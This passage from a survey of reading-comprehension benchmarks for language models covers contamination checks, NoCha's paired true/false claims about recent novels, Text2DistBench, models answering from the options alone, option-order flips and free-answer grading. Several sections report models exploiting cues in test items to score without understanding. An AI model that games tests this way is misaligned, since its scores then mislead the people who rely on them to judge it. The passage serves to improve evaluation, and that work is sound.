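A model that has already seen the passage will score higher when the passage is withheld, and may also score higher when it is given, because the model is rereading a familiar text. A model that has seen the item can answer correctly without reading the passage, though rewording the question should reduce this gain. Exposure to discussion of the passage or item varies most in its effect. A plot summary helps with questions about main events but seldom with those about small details. A worked solution reveals the correct answer in different words, so searching for the item's text won't find it.

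In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) checked whether models could have already seen questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects without reading passages. As in BenchMarker, they searched the web for each question. They flagged 13.8 percent of 513 questions because the results contained both a good part of the question's wording and the exact text of the answer. The count depends heavily on the definition, since 40.7 percent of the questions shared at least some wording with a web page.

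In a separate experiment, GPT-4o reworded 100 other MMLU questions. Six models averaged 61.5 percent on the originals, 56.4 percent on paraphrases and 54.5 percent on versions that described the main people or things without naming them. Models that had memorized the wording of the questions would lose marks this way. But a description is also harder to follow than a name, and GPT-4o may have changed the meaning of some questions. One model's score rose by nearly nine points on the paraphrases.

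The researchers also hid one wrong option in each of the first 513 questions and asked each model to write it. On average the models reproduced it exactly 14.2 percent of the time. This is better evidence of memorisation, because the exact wording of a wrong option seldom appears outside the question itself, although a model can infer some missing options from the others, such as "neither" after "both". The study's headline figure, that 72.5 percent of questions showed signs of memorisation, is much less convincing because it also counts questions in which a model filled in one missing word, which a good reader can often do from the rest of the sentence.

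None of this measures whether a model has already seen a passage, which is usually checked by asking the questions without the passage. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) object that a model that can't answer without the passage may still benefit from having seen it before, once the text is in front of it. Changing the names in a well-known novel doesn't hide it either. When they gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts with altered names, it recognised the originals and identified the changes. They judged it safest to test models on texts published after the models were trained.

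### Claims from people who had read the book

NoCha has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, of which 63 came out in 2023 or 2024 and four are classics. The books average nearly 99,000 words, about 20 times the length of a QuALITY text.

Paying people to read whole novels would have been expensive, so the researchers recruited 23 people who had already read recent books. Each wrote a true claim about a book, then a false one about the same events, so that if one was true the other had to be false. The instructions warned against simply swapping one name for another. Writers also explained why each false claim was false. The whole set cost $3,330, or about $3.33 a pair, compared with $9.10 for one QuALITY question. The researchers' own time was a larger expense, since two of them each spent about 160 hours corresponding with the writers.

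NoCha's website gives an example from a fantasy novel, *The Tainted Cup*. In the true claim, a skilled character called Nusis cannot work out which portal a key opens, and in the false claim she can. The "key" is really a cure for a poison, so there is no portal to find. A reader who has missed this will have trouble explaining why she fails.

To check the labels, the researchers asked other people who had read the same books to judge 152 claims, and these readers agreed with the label on 148. One disagreement arose because the writer of a claim about *The Great Gatsby* had confused the novel with a film of it.

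### Scoring by pairs

A model receives the whole book and one claim from a pair, and answers true or false. It never sees the two claims together, so it cannot compare them as it could compare the options in an ordinary multiple-choice question. It earns credit only if it judges both claims correctly.

Suppose a model can't tell true claims from false ones and answers "true" with probability *p*. It gets a share *p* of the true claims right and 1 − *p* of the false ones, which averages 50 percent whatever *p* is. To earn a pair, it has to answer "true" to one claim and "false" to the other, which happens with probability

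*p*(1 − *p*).

A model that guesses "true" with probability *p* on every claim, without regard to what the claim says, labels both claims in a pair correctly with probability *p*(1 − *p*). This is 25 percent for coin flips (*p* = 0.5), 16 percent if *p* is 0.8 and zero if the model always answers "true". Favoring one answer therefore lowers a guessing model's expected accuracy on pairs, but not on single claims, where it stays at 50 percent.

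| Test-taker | True claims right (%) | False claims right (%) | Pairs right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "true" | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 75.9 | 55.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.2 | 64.7 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.7 | 83.7 | 48.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3 | 83.5 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2 | 78.8 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51.7 | 78.1 | 34.2 |
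| Gemma-10M | 77.5 | 18.7 | 7.5 |

GPT-4o and Gemma-10M, a very small downloadable model, got the same share of true claims right, but Gemma-10M did so by calling nearly every claim true. None of the five downloadable models tested did better than random guessing on pairs of claims.

GPT-4o judged 617 pairs and got both claims right in 344. It called both claims true in 134 pairs, called both false in 124, and reversed the two in only 15. So it gave the same answer to two contradictory claims in 42 percent of pairs, but when its answers differed, they were right 96 percent of the time. It seems mostly to have overlooked the detail that separated the claims. It would probably have scored higher if it had seen both claims together and chosen between them, so a NoCha score is not comparable with accuracy on a two-option question.

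For a fair comparison, human accuracy must also be measured by pair. The paper reports that the second readers agreed with the labels on 72 of 76 pairs, or 95 percent.

Pair scoring reduces credit for lucky guesses, but a model can still give a faulty explanation for a correct answer. Three of the researchers checked models' explanations for correct answers about books the researchers had read. They found errors in 16.9 percent of Claude 3 Opus's explanations, 21.7 percent of GPT-4o's and 65.9 percent of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. In one case GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about who had helped a killer dispose of a body, but supported its answer with a sentence that isn't in the novel.

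### Which claims were hardest

Readers judged how much of the book was needed to check each of 121 pairs. A sentence or two was enough for 12.4 percent of them, 39.7 percent needed a longer passage, and 47.9 percent needed reasoning across the book. The six commercial models averaged 59.8 percent on the first group, 47.6 percent on the second and 41.6 percent on the third. The first figure is rough because that group has only about 15 pairs. But GPT-4 Turbo had scored 100 percent on a popular test that hides one unrelated sentence in a long document and asks the model to find it, so finding a sentence that belongs to the story is evidently harder than finding an unrelated one.

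The researchers also replaced the book with excerpts that a search program chose by matching words with the claim. With 50 excerpts, about 17 percent of an average book, GPT-4o got 49.7 percent of all pairs right. On the pairs that readers thought needed the whole book, it scored 41.4 percent, about what the commercial models averaged with the whole book. Either the excerpts often contained enough information to judge the claims, or the models made little use of the rest of the book.

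For four collections of short pieces, the researchers gave models either the whole collection or only the story that the claim was about. Claude 3 Opus scored as much as 44.5 points lower with the whole collection, while the Gemini models' scores changed little. A model can therefore score low on NoCha because the text is long, even if it could have understood the parts separately.

The commercial models scored 56.4 percent on historical fiction, 46.8 percent on contemporary fiction and 38.8 percent on fantasy and other speculative fiction. General knowledge presumably helps with a novel set in the real past even if the novel is new.

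### Whether new books made a difference

The four classics allow a rough check, because every model had almost certainly met them in training. GPT-4o got 73 percent of the pairs about *The Great Gatsby* right, compared with 55 percent on the other books, but that is only 15 pairs. The published totals also show how the Claude and Gemini models did on 48 pairs about classics:

| Model | Classics (%) | Other books (%) |
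|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 50 | 49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48 | 48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 31 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23 | 42 |

These four models showed no visible advantage on classic novels, although they had seen the books and much of the writing about them in training. The claims about classics may have been harder, and 48 pairs are too few to reveal a gain of a few points. But Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) also found, in *CLIPPER*, that possible exposure to older public-domain novels made no difference to how well small models judged claims about them. For claims this detailed, keeping the items private may matter more than using new books, at least with models of that period. Stronger models may remember more of their training text.

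Scores have risen since. In February 2025, according to Pham and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-preview led with 67.4 percent, still far below human readers. That figure is nearly two years old, so it is a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

### Text2DistBench and the price of automation

NoCha depends on finding people who have read the right books. Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2026) describe a test that needs no human writers, Text2DistBench, in *Beyond Facts*. Its texts are YouTube comments on new films and songs:

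1. Software finds films and songs that came out at least six months after the end of the models' training data, and collects comments on their trailers or music videos.
2. Three language models label each comment by topic (for films, the acting, story, visuals or sound) and as positive or negative. The majority decides. The software drops comments on which there is no majority, and those that cover several topics.
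3. The software counts the labels.
4. It fills in question templates, which ask for the percentage in each category, the most common category or the second most common.

One template asks whether most comments about the acting are positive or negative. The researchers tested a version with 540 questions about 20 films and songs from July to October 2025, using 50 comments on each film or song.

On questions that ask for percentages, a model's score is 1 minus half the sum of its errors. If 70 percent of comments are positive and 30 percent negative, a model that estimates 60 and 40 is off by 0.1 on each share and scores 0.9. An answer of 50–50 would score 0.8, so high scores on these questions are less impressive than they look. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.88, compared with 0.58 for always giving equal shares. It named the most common category 84 percent of the time and the second most common 73 percent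 of the time, while random guessing gets about 31 percent on each.

The researchers also ran a version of the no-passage test, giving models the description of the film or song but none of the comments. Every model still beat the random baseline. The films were new, but people probably comment on new films much as they did on old ones. A model can therefore guess well about a text that is too recent for it to remember the answer.

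Automation also limits the kinds of questions a test can include. Templates can produce questions about how many comments praise a song's lyrics, but not about why one listener changed her mind. Each comment is short and makes sense by itself, so a model can classify the comments one at a time and add up the results without building the connected picture of events that Sugawara and colleagues call a situation model. The software also discards comments that the labelling models give different labels, and these probably include the ones that need the most careful interpretation.

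The answer keys also depend on the labelling models. Human judges agreed with 95 percent of the labels, which leaves two or three doubtful ones in every 50 comments. That matters little when a question is about a large majority, but it could easily change which of eight combinations of topic and attitude is second most common. One of the labelling models, Grok 4 Fast, also took the test, and the other two are smaller models from the same families as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 4 Fast, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average scores on every type of question. They may be the best models, but a model could also score higher because it tends to label comments the way the labelling models do.

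Claims about novels become narrower in a similar way when a model writes them. When Pham and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of claims directly from whole books, only 26.9 percent of the claims they checked were free of faults. Having it work from chapter outlines raised this to 83.3 percent, at about five cents a claim, though 9.1 percent were still invalid. These claims were also easier than NoCha's. A small model trained on 16,000 of them judged 76.0 percent of new machine-written pairs correctly but only 32.2 percent of NoCha's, probably because human readers write about details that an outline leaves out.

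### Keeping a test new and private

A model trained in 2026 may have seen the text, reviews and plot summaries of a book published in 2024, so NoCha needs new books. Its leaderboard page, *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, records the addition of 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024. The researchers tested the new pairs only on models that had beaten chance on the original claims, and usually only on the latest version of each, so two scores on the leaderboard may come from different sets of claims. Testing every model again would be fairer but expensive, since the first round cost about $8,000 in fees to model providers. Text2DistBench is much cheaper to renew because its makers can rerun the software, but people checked the labels of only one version.

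Copyright prevents the researchers from publishing the new novels, and they withhold the claims so that developers can't train on them. Outsiders therefore can't check the items for faults the way Zyrianova and colleagues checked RACE. The researchers have published the list of books and a sample of claims about the classics. A sceptic could read one of the novels and write similar pairs, but couldn't tell whether a particular label in the private set was wrong. Developers have to ask the researchers to test their models.

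Keeping the claims private also doesn't hide them from the companies whose models are tested. Karpinska and colleagues note that a company's own interface is often the only way to reach its model, and testing it that way sends the company the book and the claims. The prompts leave out the answers, but anyone who saw two nearly identical claims about one novel would know that exactly one was true and could read the book to find out which. The test maker has to trust the company not to train on the claims. Researchers can avoid this problem with downloadable models by running them on their own machines. For other models, the practical protection is again to keep replacing the claims, so that those a company has seen are soon dropped from the test.

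## Current language models that see only the options

After training on thousands of similar items, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 beat chance on reading tests without seeing the passages. Many newer models can pick the right option without that training, even when they see neither the question nor the passage. Some researchers blame the tests for this, while others think it partly reflects the models' skill.

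### Four models and three explanations

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four downloadable models only the options from MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions. Each prompt began with 5 to 25 solved examples to show the format. They compared the results with a *majority baseline*, the score for always choosing the letter most often correct, which is about 25 percent on a four-option test.

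The models clearly beat the baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, and larger models tended to do better. The biggest gain was on HellaSwag, where Meta's LLaMA-2 chose the real ending 58.5 percent of the time without seeing the description it belonged to. A language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, so LLaMA-2 may have picked out the real ones by a difference in style, despite the filtering.

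The models might have memorised the answers during training. To check, the researchers gave them the questions with the correct answer printed beside all four letters, with nothing beside the letters, or with no options at all. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could do well on these tests. The models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin, so they probably had not memorised the letters. But a model that had memorised the words of an answer and not its letter would fail all three tests and could still recognise the answer among the options.

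Another possibility was that some options look right or wrong by themselves. The researchers showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. To compare the results with ordinary scores, they calculated how often the model would pick the key if it chose at random among the options it accepted. If it accepted two options and one was the key, it scored 1/2. If it rejected the key and accepted another option, it scored 0, and if it rejected all four, it scored 1/4 for a guess. On ARC and MMLU these scores were lower than when the models saw all four options together, so the models must have been comparing the options.

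In slides about the work, Balepur and colleagues illustrate such a comparison with an algebra question whose options are "1", "2", "2, 3" and "6". The correct answer is "2, 3", the only option with two numbers. On HellaSwag, however, two of the models did better when they judged each ending separately, so some endings probably contained clues to whether they were correct.

The models might also have guessed the missing question. The researchers asked each model to write a question to fit the options and then answer it. This worked about as well as choosing directly on ARC and MMLU, and in 11 of 12 cases it worked better than answering a random question from the same test. They then examined 50 ARC items that LLaMA-2 got right in this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the model's question, and 18 of those 43 questions meant the same as the original, though none had the same wording.

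Guessing the question probably explains some, but not all, of the models' success. The two methods agreed only moderately on which items the models got right, with an average kappa of 0.32 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Models that reason first

In their 2025 study, Balepur and colleagues tested 12 newer models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Each model answered with and without step-by-step reasoning, and with and without the question. All of them scored well above chance when given only the options. GPT-5 scored 55.7 percent on ARC this way. Under the all-or-nothing formula, that is equivalent to answering 41 percent of the items from the options and guessing the rest.

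Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and test when the models saw complete items, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort made it write much more but only slightly improved its guesses from the options alone.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, seem to disagree. They tested 27 models on the options alone, and the worst of those trained to reason beat the best of the others. But they compared different models, whereas Balepur and colleagues (2025) switched reasoning on and off in the same model. Both results could be right if training a model to reason also makes it better at guessing, even with reasoning switched off.

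Raman and colleagues also replaced one option in every item with "No other option is correct". It replaced the key in a quarter of the four-option items and a distractor in the rest. When the models were given only these options, the reasoning models' lead shrank by more than half, partly because they chose the new option too often. They chose it 56 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the other models, although it was right only 25 percent of the time. In their reasoning, they often treated the missing question as a trick. The smaller lead therefore only partly reflects how much the models had depended on seeing the key.

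### Removing the passage and the question

ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA test knowledge, and their items have no passages. HellaSwag items include some text, but the task is to choose the most plausible continuation. A high options-only score on any of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about reading tests.

*No Question, No Passage, No Problem*, a 2025 study, found that models consistently beat the majority baseline on five multiple-choice reading benchmarks even with both the passage and the question removed. The researchers also had models try two strategies, discarding the distractors one by one and inventing a passage that would make an option correct. Both strategies scored about as well as choosing directly from the options, which the researchers took to suggest that the models were reasoning and not just exploiting flaws in the items.

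Similar scores are weak evidence for that conclusion. A model that prefers an option because it is the longest can easily invent a passage to support it, and will get the same score with either method. Checking whether the invented passages resemble the real ones, as the 2024 study did for questions, would be more informative.

### Whether a good guess reveals a bad item

Chandak and colleagues consider models' ability to pick the right answer from the options alone a basic weakness of the multiple-choice format. To measure how easily a model can do this, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on options without questions and tested it on options it had not seen.

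| Test | What it asks for | Chance (%) | Options-only accuracy (%) | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | A plausible ending | 25 | 93 | 0.91 |
| HellaSwag | A plausible ending | 25 | 87 | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | A true answer | 50 | 83 | 0.66 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam knowledge | 10 | 41 | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate knowledge | 10 | 34 | 0.27 |
| MMLU | Exam knowledge | 25 | 39 | 0.19 |

The last column is the share of items that the model could answer from the options alone, according to the all-or-nothing formula. The same formula applied to RoBERTa's options-only scores gives 0.20 on RACE and 0.13 on OneStopQA.

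Models prompted with only the options do worse on GoldenSwag, a corrected part of HellaSwag, than on the original, but Qwen3-4B did better on it after training. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B scored 23 percent when prompted and 41 percent after training. A test maker who checks for clues in the options only by prompting a model can therefore miss most of them.

These high scores don't show that models use the same clues in an ordinary test. A model that has not trained on a test's options may never detect what distinguishes the right ones, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model won't necessarily use a shortcut when it can also see the question.

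In their 2025 study, Balepur and colleagues argue that a model's success with only the options is not always a flaw. They read 180 explanations that three models gave for their options-only answers on ARC and sorted them by strategy. Some strategies were shallow, as when one model picked "1.5" because it was the "messiest" number. But models more often recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements, looked for what the options had in common or tried to infer the missing question.

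For example, a model given only the options "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum" identified trees as the only renewable resource and aluminum as the only metal. It inferred that a teacher was more likely to ask about renewable resources, and correctly chose "trees".

When a model guessed a question and then chose the right answer, the guess had the same meaning as the real question 83 percent of the time on ARC and 77 percent on MMLU. When it chose the wrong answer, the figures were 9 and 13 percent. The 83 percent covers only successes in which the explanation mentioned a question, and many explanations did not. The models could have remembered some of the questions, though none of the guesses matched the original wording exactly.

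A model's explanation may not reveal how it chose its answer, so the researchers checked the explanations in several ways. In one check, they altered 42 ARC items that the models had answered correctly, for instance by making the correct option false or printing it twice. The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. In another, GPT-5 correctly identified the option a model had picked from its explanation more than 90 percent of the time. These results make the explanations useful evidence but don't prove that they are complete.

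Reading the explanations can help a test maker. For the item with the car engine and the three kitchen goods, a test maker could learn both the fault and a way to repair it from Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanation.

Replacing the engine with a gas stove did not make the options equally attractive, however. The glass bottle, a distractor, was now the odd one out, because Gemini classed the other three as having to do with heating or preserving things. A model that picks the odd one out would get this item wrong even though it understood no less than before. If a test maker repaired every item this way, a model could learn to avoid the odd one out, much as RoBERTa learned to avoid inserted sentences. The OneStopQA rule deals with this better because it requires the option that stands out to be the key no more often than any other.

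### Why the defence fails for reading

The strength of this defence depends on the purpose of the item. A model that guesses the question about renewable resources still has to know that trees are renewable, which is what the science teacher wanted to find out. Its answer is some evidence of its knowledge of science, even though it skipped part of the test.

A reading item is supposed to show whether someone understood a particular text. Suppose a model sees only the four options about Nadia's goats: the keeper had sold their hay, Nadia had no way to reach them, she had forgotten what day it was, or a fox had frightened them off their food. It might infer that the question asks why the goats were hungry, but all four options would answer that, and only the story shows which one is true. If the model chooses correctly because stories about islands often involve trouble with boats, it has reasoned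 well about stories in general without using any information from this one.

Inventing a passage has the same problem. A model could imagine a coherent story in which a fox frightens the goats, and it would choose the wrong answer. Researchers at ETS similarly defended students who pieced together the theme of a missing SAT passage from its questions, and their defence has the same weakness.

Liusie and colleagues take the same view of reading tests, and offer their measure of effective options to help designers ensure that every question tests comprehension. So on a reading test, an options-only score above chance does count against the questions, even if the model reached it by clever means.

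A model that can answer from the options alone may still use the passage when it has one. In the 2025 study, the researchers also read what models wrote when shown the ARC and MMLU questions along with the options. The models still mentioned shallow cues, but usually after solving the problem. One, for example, added that some of the speeds offered for a turtle were too fast to be plausible. Those questions had no passages, so someone would have to repeat the analysis on a reading test to learn whether models also use the passage first and the cues afterwards.

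### Correct answers that are more common in print

A model trained on a huge amount of text may also recognise some options better than others. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, give the example of "Paris", "Tallinn" and "Antananarivo". Paris appears far more often in print, so if it is the correct answer, a test-taker could choose it without seeing the question.

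To measure each option's prevalence, they searched Wikipedia for the five passages closest in meaning to all the options of an item taken together, then assigned each passage to the option it most resembled. If three of the five passages were closest to "Paris", the prevalence of "Paris" was 0.6. They did this for university exam questions in biopsychology and immunopharmacology and for SciQ, a public set of science questions.

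Correct answers tended to be more prevalent than distractors. Always choosing the most prevalent option beat chance by 0.9 points (on the three-option biopsychology questions) to 9.0 points (on SciQ). When Qwen3 models wrote new distractors, the gain on SciQ was as high as 14 points. With distractors from two other models, the rule did about as well as chance or worse, so test makers can't assume that machine-written distractors will add or remove this cue.

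People would find this cue hard to see. Zotos and colleagues asked 106 people which of an item's options the public would recognise most widely. The correct answers mostly did not stand out, and in some sets people tended to choose options that were less prevalent in Wikipedia. Human reviewers could therefore approve an item that gives a small advantage to a system trained on text.

The study doesn't show that language models use this cue, and it covers only factual questions. The cue probably matters less for reading items about invented characters, whose options are often whole sentences. It could matter for an item like the RACE question that asks where the first postage stamp was made.

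### Options that give less away

Test makers often respond to guessing by adding harder distractors. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, and a language model wrote many of the new distractors. Raman and colleagues found that, after allowing for the lower chance score, most models gained less from the options alone on MMLU-Pro, but two Mistral models gained more. The trained Qwen3-4B also did better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, with *g* rising from 0.19 to 0.34. It had probably learned to recognise the language model's writing, as RoBERTa did with AdvRACE's new distractors.

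*Possible Stories* (2022) takes a different approach and uses the same set of options for several questions. For example, a test maker could offer "Nadia", "the keeper", "the goats" and "the wind" as the options for four questions about the story:

- Who rowed to the island every morning?
- Who had been asleep since noon?
- Who was bleating at dusk?
- What tore the plank from the boat?

The four items share the same four options, and each option is the key once. A system that sees only the options cannot tell the items apart, so if it always gives the same answer, it will get exactly one right, or 25 percent. The options' style, length and word frequency don't change this score. If the four options served only two questions, the system could score as much as 50 percent, so the protection depends on how many of the options are the key to a question.

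The design doesn't protect against guessing from the question. A reader doesn't need the story to work out that goats bleat and that the wind tears planks off boats. In experiments with *Possible Stories*, a trained model scored relatively high without the passage, although its options-only score was lower than on RACE and two other reading tests.

### Answers that change with the order of the options

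Even a model that can see the question may choose a different answer when the options are reordered. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) tested four small models on 1,140 questions from MMLU and 1,172 from ARC. They rotated the options through every position and counted a question as flipped if the model did not choose the same answer each time.

On MMLU, GPT-4.1 mini flipped on 20 percent of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23 percent, Qwen2.5-7B on 31 percent and Llama-3.1-8B on 55 percent. The rates were lower on ARC, where the models also got more questions right. The researchers did not repeat every experiment, so some of the flips could be due to random variation in the companies' services.

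The overall results can hide this instability. When Llama reasoned first, its flip rate hardly changed, but the flips no longer favoured particular positions, so its accuracy became nearly the same wherever the correct answer was placed.

Testers can ask each question once for every rotation of its options and take the most common answer. With reasoning, this gave the highest accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. It takes four requests for a four-option question, and the model still sees the options, so it can use any clues in them.

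### Free answers matched to the key

The more radical remedy is to hide the options. Chandak and colleagues recommend showing the model only the question and having it write its own answer, which a second model compares with the key. In a reading test, the first model would also get the passage.

The researchers first tried the method on mathematics problems, where a program can check a free answer reliably. They measured agreement with that program using Scott's pi, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

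| Way of marking | Agreement with the program (Scott's pi) |
|---|---|
| Small model compares the answer with the key | 0.97 |
| Large model judges the answer without the key | 0.72 |
| Model under test judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In 85 percent of the cases where ordinary multiple choice and the program disagreed, multiple choice had given credit to a model that could not produce the answer. Judging each option separately gave about the same average accuracy as matching free answers, around 50 percent, but agreed much less about which questions the model got right. Similar average scores therefore don't show that two tests measure the same ability.

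Free-answer tests also leave models more room to improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, scores dropped by more than 20 percent without the options, and the best model got 60 percent. Several models changed places in the rankings. Matching usually cost no more than multiple choice, because the models wrote longer responses when they had options.

Raman and colleagues estimated how much of the difference between the two formats comes from lucky guesses. They assumed, as the all-or-nothing formula does, that a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer. A model that answers 60 percent of questions correctly without options should therefore score 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25, or 70 percent, when given four options. If it scores 90 percent, the other 20 points must come from using the options.

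By this measure, nearly all the models tested gained more from the options than lucky guessing would explain. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher, before correcting for luck, when they saw the options before reasoning. When reasoning models got a question right with the options and wrong without them, they had chosen the option closest to the answer they had worked out only about 23 percent of the time. The comparison covers only questions whose answers a program could check, such as numbers and formulas, so the gap on reading tests could be quite different.

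### The errors that matching adds

Hanna and Feng tried a compromise in which the model answers freely and a second step matches its answer to one of the options. For the matching, they used either the same language model or a simpler program that looked first for the same words and then for the option closest in meaning. They also tested both versions while letting the model see the options as it wrote its answer.

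| Accuracy on MMLU (%) | Ordinary multiple choice | Options hidden, language model matches | Options hidden, simpler program matches | Options visible, simpler program matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 81.6 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 83.1 | 44.7 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 | 68.5 | 40.7 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 59.4 | 37.4 | 59.0 |

The simpler program did badly when the options were hidden, probably because a model words its answer differently when it has not seen them. The program found no match for 230 of Claude's 1,140 answers and marked only 56 percent of the rest correct. Anyone relying on that score alone would greatly underestimate the model.

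Matching with a language model worked much better, but it reintroduced some of the effect of option order. When the researchers kept the free answer fixed and rotated the options shown to the matching model, the final choice still changed on 13 percent of the MMLU questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 49 percent for Llama. This probably happens most often when the free answer fits none of the options and the matcher has to pick one anyway. If it picks the key, the model gets credit for a wrong answer. Chandak and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the free answer only with the key, so the matcher can reject an answer and there are no options to order.

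A matcher that sees only the key can still be too strict or too lenient. In the story about Nadia, the key is that she had no way to reach the goats. A model might reply that the wind had torn a plank from her boat. This is a good answer, but a matcher without the passage could reject it because it mentions neither the goats nor the crossing. Giving the matcher the passage too would be safer, though it could then make new mistakes by misreading it. A matcher could also accept a vague answer, or one that lists several reasons so that one of them might match. Chandak and colleagues did not test how easily a model could get such answers accepted.

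Many questions also can't be used without their options. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions they considered, because the questions were too vague without the options or had several correct answers. Most of those that remained were about science and mathematics. Raman and colleagues removed any questions that depended on the options when preparing their free-answer set, including those that ask what a reader can conclude from a passage.

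Reading tests rely heavily on questions with more than one good answer. Some RACE questions ask for the best title for a passage, and a reader could suggest dozens of good ones. A test maker who kept only the questions with one short answer would mostly be asking for names, places and stated facts, which a reader can find without following the whole text. The test maker could keep some of the others by listing acceptable answers, but someone would have to write each list and check it against the passage.

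Hiding the options also doesn't stop a model from answering with facts it learned in training. A model can name the person who thought of using postage stamps without reading the RACE passage, whether or not the question lists four names. A free-answer reading test therefore still needs a control run without the passages.

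## BenchMarker: a 2026 audit of benchmarks against item-writing rules

Hiding the options hides the clues in them, but many reading questions don't work without options. Test makers who keep the options have to write good ones. Teachers have collected advice on this for decades, but researchers who build benchmarks seldom use it. Balepur and colleagues found that 23 percent of 39 papers introducing multiple-choice benchmarks reported no quality control. In February 2026 they published BenchMarker, software that checks items against writing rules from education. It also checks for clues in the options and for copies of the items on the web.

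### Where the rules come from

Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002), in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, compared 31 guidelines with the advice in 27 textbooks and the results of 27 studies and reviews. Agreement among textbooks is weak evidence for a rule, because their writers may have learned the rules from one another. *Advances in Item Design* argues that item writing has little scientific basis and that most writers rely on experience or a mentor's advice.

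BenchMarker uses a shorter list from Tarrant, Knierim and colleagues (2006), in *The frequency of item writing flaws in multiple-choice questions*. They started with 32 guidelines, read 250 questions from a Hong Kong nursing department's exams and kept the 19 that those questions broke. Four reviewers then checked all 2,770 of the department's questions from a five-year period. Of these, 46 percent broke at least one rule and 12 percent broke more than one. Because the list is based on nursing teachers' mistakes, it could miss mistakes that crowd workers or language models make more often.

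Six of the 19 rules matter most for the answer options. The examples below use the question about why Nadia's goats were still hungry. The correct answer is that she had no way to reach them.

| Rule | Option that breaks it | Repaired option |
|---|---|---|
| Make every distractor plausible | The goats had forgotten how to eat. | A fox had frightened them off their food. |
| Have only one best answer | Nobody had brought them any food. | Nadia had brought the wrong food. |
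| Keep the options similar in length and detail | Nadia had no way to reach them, because the wind had torn a plank from her boat. (key) | Nadia had no way to reach them. |
| Give the options the same grammatical form | Their hay | The keeper had sold their hay. |
| Avoid absolute words such as "always" | Nadia was always ill on Thursdays. | Nadia was ill that day. |
| Don't repeat the question's words in the key | Nadia could not get to the hungry goats. (key) | Nadia had no way to reach them. |

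NBME's *Multiple-Choice-Item Formats* (2003), a guide for medical examiners, separates flaws that help people who are good at taking tests from flaws that make a question difficult for irrelevant reasons. Five of the six faults in the table mainly help good test-takers. The sixth, a second right answer, lowers careful readers' scores, as do unclear questions, which Tarrant and colleagues found more often than any other flaw. A count of broken rules therefore combines faults that raise scores with faults that lower them.

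The list also has no rule that compares the options with a passage, a gap that matters for reading tests. Its rule about repeated words compares the key with the question. An item could therefore follow all 19 rules and still be answerable through the exact-match shortcut. The closest rule to passage dependence says that if a question comes with a vignette, such as a description of a patient, students should need it to answer.

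### How the software checks an item

BenchMarker runs three checks on each item, all of which rely on language models as judges:

1. It searches Google for the question together with its key, and GPT-5 reads the results. It flags the item if a page contains the question in the same or nearly the same words, but not if the page only contains the facts needed to answer it.
2. It shows the options without the question to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each chooses an answer and guesses what the question was. A judge then compares the guessed question with the real one. The item has a shortcut if the models pick the key but their guessed question does not match, and the majority of the three models decides.
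3. It asks a model about each of the 19 rules separately, giving it a definition and six examples. When a case is borderline, the model should pass the item.

The second check follows the researchers' earlier argument that a model that infers the missing question has not really cheated. The third check accounts for most of the cost, which is 10 to 15 cents an item with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and two or three cents with a smaller model.

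### How often the judges agree with people

To test the judges, the researchers compared them with 8,042 human judgements, about half of which came from an earlier study of university exam questions. Simple percentages of agreement can mislead here, because two people who flagged items at random would still agree on many of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often the two judges agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. On shortcuts, GPT-5 agreed with the human judge on 82 percent of items, compared with about 54 percent expected by chance. Kappa is therefore 0.28/0.46, or 0.61, which means their agreement was about 60 percent of the way from chance to perfect.

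| GPT-5 as the judge | Agreement with people (%) | Agreement expected by luck (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item is online | 71 | 49 | 0.44 |
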